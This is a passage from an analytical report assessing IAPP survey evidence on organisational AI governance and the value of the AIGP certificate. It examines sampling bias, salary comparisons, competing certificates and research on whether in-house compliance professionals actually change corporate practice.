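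Little of this survey evidence is specific to AI. The most relevant finding is that 68% of organisations include AI governance in their wider digital governance. This figure needs some caution because it comes from a summary of the IAPP's report by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, in its blog post *IAPP's 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report*.

The IAPP ran the survey again in 2026. Its *Navigate* (2026) gave some first results in June, but the IAPP does not seem to have published a full report as of early December. Nearly 600 people each chose the three most important risks from a list of 22. AI came second at 23%, just behind political neglect of governance and compliance at 24%.

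The IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice* (2024), also made with FTI, is mainly guidance for people building a programme, and its consumer trust research covers the public's views on privacy. Neither measures how many organisations govern AI.

The IAPP also studies the software market, and its vendor report covers companies that sell AI governance tools. *RegTech Report 2026* (Jones, 2026) covers compliance software in general and draws on more than 600 responses from February to April 2026. It describes a crowded market in which many organisations have accumulated tools that do not always work together, and a growing number are considering a change of supplier. In a case study from the Credo AI report, Boston Consulting Group compared the AI risk tools on sale, found none that met its needs and built its own.

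### Which results can be compared across years

The IAPP surveys a different group each year and often changes its questions. The table sets out the figures that look most like trends.

| What respondents reported | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance is a top-five priority | 33% | 47% | – |
| Privacy team has taken on AI governance work | 57% | 59% | – |
| Lack of training or certification is a challenge | 33% | 13% | – |
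| Has an AI governance function, or probably will within a year | 60% | – | – |
| Is working on AI governance | – | 77% | – |
| Includes AI governance in digital governance | – | – | 68% |

The first row is the best evidence of a trend, because the IAPP asked about top-five priorities in both years. The *Governance Report 2023 Infographic* (2023) gives the 2023 figure and also shows AI governance rising from ninth place in 2022 to second. The rise of 14 percentage points in the first row is too large to be due to chance differences in who answered, unless the mix of respondents changed a great deal. The two-point rise in the second row could easily be chance.

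The fall from 33% to 13% in the third row is harder to interpret. The IAPP had launched its AIGP course in the meantime, so training was easier to find. But respondents in 2024 chose from a list of 21 challenges, and a change in the list or its wording could also have lowered the figure.

The IAPP asked a different question for each of the last three rows, so the rise and fall in their figures does not show that AI governance spread quickly and then declined.

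The same problem affects the risk rankings. The IAPP's *Navigate* (2025) put privacy first at 58%, and Captain Compliance gives 54% for AI that year, more than twice the 2026 figure. When everyone chooses three risks, the percentages add up to 300. In 2025 the seven most popular risks alone add up to 333, so respondents must have been able to choose more than three. Comparing the two years' figures therefore can't show whether concern about AI fell.

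### Who answers, and how that could inflate the 77%

The respondents are largely people already connected to the IAPP. It sent the 2023 and 2025 surveys to its members, and in 2026 it placed an open invitation above an article on its website, *Digital governance in 2026* (LaLonde, 2026). The article urges readers to take part, partly because the results help guide policy. The 671 people who answered in 2024 are less than 1% of the 80,000 the IAPP says it represents.

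*Responsible AI Management*, an Ohio State University study by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, surveyed US companies between February and July 2023 with funding from Cisco. The IAPP emailed the survey to 35,000 recipients of its daily newsletter, and three other organisations sent it to their members. The researchers also recruited through LinkedIn. They received 75 usable responses.

Hirsch and colleagues warn that people at companies with weak programmes or none may have been less inclined to respond, which would make the results too optimistic. Even so, most respondents described their programmes as early-stage. The IAPP's own surveys drew many more responses, but a larger sample does not remove this bias.

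Self-selection could produce the 77% even if only half of organisations were working on AI governance. Suppose the invitation reaches 10,000 organisations, and half of them are doing this work. People who do it have a reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it, so suppose 10% of those organisations reply, compared with 3% of the rest. The IAPP would then receive 500 replies from the first group and 150 from the second, so 77% of replies would come from organisations working on AI governance.

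These response rates are invented, but if the true share were 60%, the first group would need to be only a little over twice as likely to reply, which seems quite possible. There may also be some error in the other direction, because a privacy officer might answer no without knowing that the organisation's engineers already test their models for bias.

Respondents also describe their own employers, and nobody checks their answers. In the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), nine out of ten respondents were at least somewhat confident in their organisation's privacy programme. The IAPP presents the 77% as a share of organisations, but it counted individuals, so an organisation where two people replied would count twice.

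The partners have an interest in the results as well. To download FTI Technology's *Privacy and AI Governance Report 2023* (2023), readers must fill in a form that also offers marketing messages. There is no sign that a partner altered any figures, and the low numbers for recruitment and certification suggest that the IAPP publishes unwelcome results. The partners are more likely to influence which questions the IAPP asks and which answers it puts first.

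### Comparison with surveys from outside the IAPP

No fully independent survey seems to have asked the same question. The closest is by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff that also sells certificates. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) had a much larger sample than any IAPP survey. According to BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey*, 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, and 25% had no active policy.

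The 38% and the 77% are compatible, because an organisation can be "working on" AI governance without having a formal policy. The 38% is close to the 39% who told the IAPP in 2024 that they had a committee dealing with AI, so fewer than four in ten reported having a definite measure when either association asked about one. The 77% is therefore better read as the share of respondents' organisations that had started work on AI governance than as the share that had a working programme.

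Surveys by two companies reached similar conclusions. Cisco (2026) surveyed more than 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals with privacy duties in 12 markets, and concluded that ambition for AI was "outpacing readiness". EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and found that controls were not keeping up with the spread of AI systems that act on their own. Both firms have a commercial reason to report a gap, but they found much the same problem among respondents from outside the IAPP's membership drive.

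## What the AIGP is worth: job data, rival certificates and outside criticism

A certificate has value in the job market if employers ask for it or pay its holders more. The IAPP's latest work on job advertisements is the AI Governance Skills Framework of 30 September 2026, which classifies AI governance jobs, tasks and skills.

### Eight types of work

From January to July 2026, the IAPP collected public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work, drawn from several regions and industries. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* explains that the IAPP combined these profiles with its own surveys from 2023 to 2026 and with outside research on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and giving other people evidence about them. The IAPP then sorted the work into eight types and described the jobs on a template that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had designed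 for cybersecurity roles. The Center's advisory board commented on the framework, as did experts from ENISA and the World Anti-Doping Agency, which has written similar job descriptions for its own field.

Casovan's main finding is that AI governance is spread across many roles. If so, a single exam is unlikely to prepare people for all of it. She hopes later versions of the framework will link the jobs to education, but thinks the market has to mature first. For now, the exam outline gives a rough idea of how well the AIGP fits each type of job.

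| Type of work | Preparation from the AIGP | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Good | Covers the rules for a system from proposal to retirement |
| Governance | Good | Covers who is responsible for what, and staff training |
| Risk | Good | Covers impact assessments, suppliers and incidents |
| Legal | Partial | Covers the main laws, but is not a legal qualification |
| Ethics | Partial | Covers bias and other harms, mostly through laws and principles |
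| Product | Partial | Covers choosing and deploying a system, but not designing one |
| Assurance | Partial | Covers when to audit, but not how to carry out an audit |
| Technical | Weak | Covers what tests are for, but does not ask candidates to run any |

The IAPP selected only advertisements that asked for AI governance work, so its method can show what employers mean by the term but not how common the jobs are. Casovan's account of the method omits the number of advertisements and how many mentioned the AIGP. The number mentioning the AIGP would be the most direct evidence of demand for the certificate, and the IAPP could count them from the profiles it has already collected.

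Other bodies besides the IAPP classify AI governance jobs. A European agreement, CWA 18398, set out role profiles for AI professionals in 2026. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* matches them to skill levels and tells organisations to treat the results as a starting point. Employers don't yet have one agreed list of AI governance jobs to judge a certificate against.

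There is a little evidence on what employers require. Training Camp, an exam preparation company, notes that the AIGP is not on the US Defense Department's list of cyber workforce qualifications (the 8140 matrix). An article on JD Supra about the 2023 IAPP salary survey calls privacy certificates a "nice to have" for most job seekers and a "must" for some advanced or highly technical roles. The recruiter TRU Staffing Partners helped produce the survey. The article is about older privacy certificates, and the AIGP has had less time to become a requirement.

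### How many people hold it

The IAPP does not seem to have published the number of AIGP holders. Casovan and colleagues held an online discussion to mark the sale of the 10,000th AIGP training, but sales differ from the number of holders because some buyers may never have taken or passed the exam, and other candidates passed without buying the course.

The IAPP has also granted more than 100,000 certifications across all its programmes. That total counts certificates rather than people, and White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* doesn't break it down by programme. Tobey, a privacy manager at the medical device maker Medtronic, holds several IAPP credentials, but the article doesn't list the AIGP among them.

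### What the salary survey found

The main evidence on pay comes from a survey that the IAPP ran for six weeks in March and April 2025. More than 1,600 people in over 60 countries answered its 27 questions, according to *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025). The IAPP was still using the results on 25 November 2026, when LaLonde published an infographic on North American pay in *Privacy Salary Benchmark*.

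The median salary was $169,700 for people who worked in both privacy and AI governance, $151,800 for those who worked only in AI governance, and $123,000 for those who worked only in privacy. The $151,800 figure may be based on very few people. Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* says that 36% of respondents had AI responsibilities and that 96% to 98% of them also had privacy duties. On those numbers, only about 12 to 23 people worked in AI governance without privacy.

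Median pay was highest in the technology sector, at $221,000 for technical AI governance roles and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles. The AIGP prepares people least for the technical roles, which pay the most.

The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025), an infographic with the main results, reports that AIGP holders earn 26% more than people "with no certifications". At least 77% of respondents had some IAPP certificate, so the comparison leaves out most of the people without an AIGP.

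Many AIGP holders also have privacy certificates, which were linked to higher pay before the AIGP existed. In a survey, the IAPP (2023) found that people with one of its certificates earned over 13% more than people with none, and that people with several earned just over 27% more. The 26% pay gap for AIGP holders could largely reflect their privacy certificates.

AlgeriaTech, a news site, repeats another company's claim that AIGP holders in legal and compliance roles at large firms earn about $200,000. Even if this is correct, it is weak evidence that the certificate raises pay, because the IAPP's infographic gives an average of $190,000 for everyone in AI governance legal and compliance roles, with or without the certificate.

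### Why higher pay does not show that the certificate raised it

Even if employers ignored the AIGP completely, its holders could earn more on average because more of them work in North America, where pay is higher. Suppose everyone in North America earns $190,000 and everyone in Europe earns $110,000, which is close to the regional figures in the IAPP's survey. If 80 of 100 holders work in North America and 20 in Europe, their average pay is $174,000. If 35 of 100 people without the certificate work in North America and 65 in Europe, their average is $138,000. The holders then earn 26% more.

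The split between regions is invented and probably too extreme, but differences other than location, such as seniority, could also produce the gap. The IAPP's *2017 Salary Report* linked the higher pay of certified staff to certificates being more common among corporate leaders. In the United States that year, people with at least one IAPP certificate earned $135,000 on average, compared with $109,400 for those with none. The 2023 survey also found lower pay at smaller organisations, which may be less willing to pay for exams.

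These comparisons can be misleading. In a 2023 result cited in the JD Supra article, external privacy consultants with one IAPP certificate earned 76% more than those with none. A single multiple-choice exam is very unlikely to have caused so large a difference. It is more plausible that established consultants are more likely to get certified.

Kanthasamy and Jones say that their results do not necessarily prove cause and effect, but they consider it reasonable to conclude that employees with more qualifications "tend to be more valuable to their organizations". Even if that is true, a candidate can't learn from it what the exam will add. A better test would compare the later pay of people who scored just above and just below the pass mark of 300, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. The IAPP is well placed to do this because it has the scores and already runs a salary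 survey.

The AIGP may still raise pay, for example by helping someone get an interview or persuade a manager to give them AI work. Within a year, even a 1% raise on a $150,000 salary would cover the $1,049 that a self-taught non-member spends on the exam and the first maintenance fee.

Privacy staff may also want the certificate for job security. In a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, ISACA found that the median privacy team had shrunk and that half of respondents expected their privacy budget to fall in the next 12 months. Privacy staff facing such cuts have a good reason to show they can do other work, even without proof that the certificate raises pay.

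### Rival certificates

Several other organizations now offer or plan certificates in AI governance. The certificates differ mainly in the kind of work they cover and whether they require experience.

| Certificate | Purpose | Entry requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | Overseeing AI in general | None | On sale since 2024 |
| Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | Auditing AI | An existing credential | Available |
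| Advanced in AI Security Management (ISACA) | Managing AI security | An existing credential | Available |
| AI governance certificate (ISACA) | Governing AI across audit, risk and security | – | Trial stage, launch planned for early 2027 |
| AI security certificate (ISC2) | Securing AI systems | Four years of paid work, or certain ISC2 certificates | Pilot exam, launch expected in early 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 auditor | Auditing an organisation's AI management system | Vary by issuer | Available |

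ISACA's existing AI certificates build on an established profession. Training Camp notes that the audit and security certificates each require another credential first, so they show that an experienced auditor or security manager has also learned about AI. ISACA also has a certificate in AI risk.

ISACA's planned governance certificate is a closer rival to the AIGP. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA is accepting applications for the trial version. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described the certificate as an "umbrella" over professions from cybersecurity to audit and risk. Like the IAPP, ISACA supports its case with surveys of people in its own field. In one, 32% said their organisation gave no AI training to any employees.

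ISC2, the association behind the well-known CISSP cybersecurity certificate, takes a more technical approach. In July, ISC2 (2026) announced that it had begun work on an AI security certificate. Poireault (2026) reported in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* that by late October ISC2 had surveyed 10,000 volunteers about the tasks involved and was looking for 3,000 people to take a pilot exam in December. One of the exam's six domains covers governance, ethics, risk and compliance. The others include secure engineering, incident response, and threats and testing.

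ISC2 will require at least four years of paid, full-time work in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity. Candidates also need a year's experience in two or more of the exam's domains. Holders of the CISSP and five other ISC2 certificates are exempt. These rules give employers evidence of experience, which an AIGP alone cannot. They would also exclude most lawyers and privacy officers, including some who are good at AI governance.

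An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor certificate is narrower than any of these because it prepares someone to check organisations against that one standard. Many training companies issue such certificates, usually after a course of several days and an exam, so quality and price vary by provider.

The AIGP's $799 exam fee is hard to compare with its rivals' prices. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually comes with a course, the ISACA audit and security certificates are for candidates who have already paid for another credential, and the ISC2 exam is not yet on sale.

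The AIGP seems the most suitable of these certificates for a lawyer or privacy officer taking on AI work, because it is broad and has no entry requirements. An auditor would probably gain more from ISACA's audit certificate, and a security engineer has good reason to wait for ISC2's. The AIGP's position could weaken in 2027, when employers will be able to choose between two general AI governance certificates.

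### Can a company's own staff hold it to the rules?

The debate about the AIGP's wider value began before the certificate existed. When the exam went on sale, Hughes told the IAPP that it was the next step in the "large-scale professionalization of AI governance". He argued that this was needed because laws achieve little until people inside organisations apply them, and research on privacy gives that argument some support.

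Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, scholars at Berkeley, interviewed chief privacy officers at US companies for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers described their work as meeting consumers' expectations, which went beyond what the law required. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this partly to pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and the growth of a profession whose members shared good practices between firms. In their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they compared the United States with four European countries and found that privacy was most deeply built into companies in the United States and Germany.

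Bamberger and Mulligan's research suggests how a profession could make a vague law enforceable. A law may require "appropriate" safeguards without listing them, so privacy officers work out what that means, compare notes, and settle on common practices. A regulator can then ask why one company does less than its competitors. Shared training, such as the AIGP course, could speed this up for AI. The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers interviewed leading privacy officers, who had reason to describe their work favourably and were probably better than average at it.

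Waldman tested this account for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) by interviewing engineers and other technology workers who build products. He found that the ambitious ideas of chief privacy officers often did not reach these workers. Many engineers thought of privacy mainly as giving users notice or keeping data secure.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman explained how a company can appear to comply without changing much. He drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into workplace discrimination law. Edelman found that employers responded to the law with policies, offices and training, and that courts came to treat these as signs of compliance without closely checking whether they worked. Waldman argued that the same was happening in privacy, with assessments and records replacing real protection.

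In AI governance, for example, a retailer's AIGP holder might complete an impact assessment of the hiring tool from the exam outline, note that it may mark down applicants with career breaks, and file the document. If nobody then changes the software or how recruiters use its scores, the retailer will have a good record of the risk but won't have helped the applicants.

Only some of this criticism is about the IAPP itself. Grover used the association as an example in his study of the privacy technology industry. Waldman's work and Bamberger and Mulligan's work concern privacy professionals in general, many of whom are likely to be IAPP members. None of these studies examined AIGP holders, so applying them to the certification is an argument by analogy.

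Supporters of professional training can reasonably reply that Waldman's findings are a reason to train engineers too, but don't show that companies would do better with untrained compliance staff. Paperwork can also be useful if someone has to act on it. Houlihan recommends linking each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and the evidence that supported its approval. If the retailer did this, a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could find out who had known about the problem with career breaks and approved the software anyway.

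The strongest reply to the critics is to add outside checks. In December 2026, Casovan wrote that people need to independently audit and evaluate AI, and noted that calls for auditors inside leading AI companies and legal requirements for independent verifiers had made the subject more mature. This partly accepts the critics' point, because independent audits would be less necessary if a company could rely on its own staff.

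The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, have both published work titled *Going Pro* on turning AI assurance into a profession. Casovan lists both among the research behind the Skills Framework. An outside assessor is less dependent on the company than an employee, but the company often pays the assessor too and can choose another the next year. Outside assessors therefore also need protection from commercial pressure, and they need technical skills that the AIGP does not test.

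A certificate cannot give an employee the power to block a decision. The GDPR strengthens the position of data protection officers by requiring that they report to the highest level of management and forbidding employers to dismiss or penalise them for doing their job. The AIGP carries no such protection. If its holder at the retailer objects to the hiring software, the outcome depends on how much authority the retailer has given that person and whether senior managers are willing to delay the purchase.
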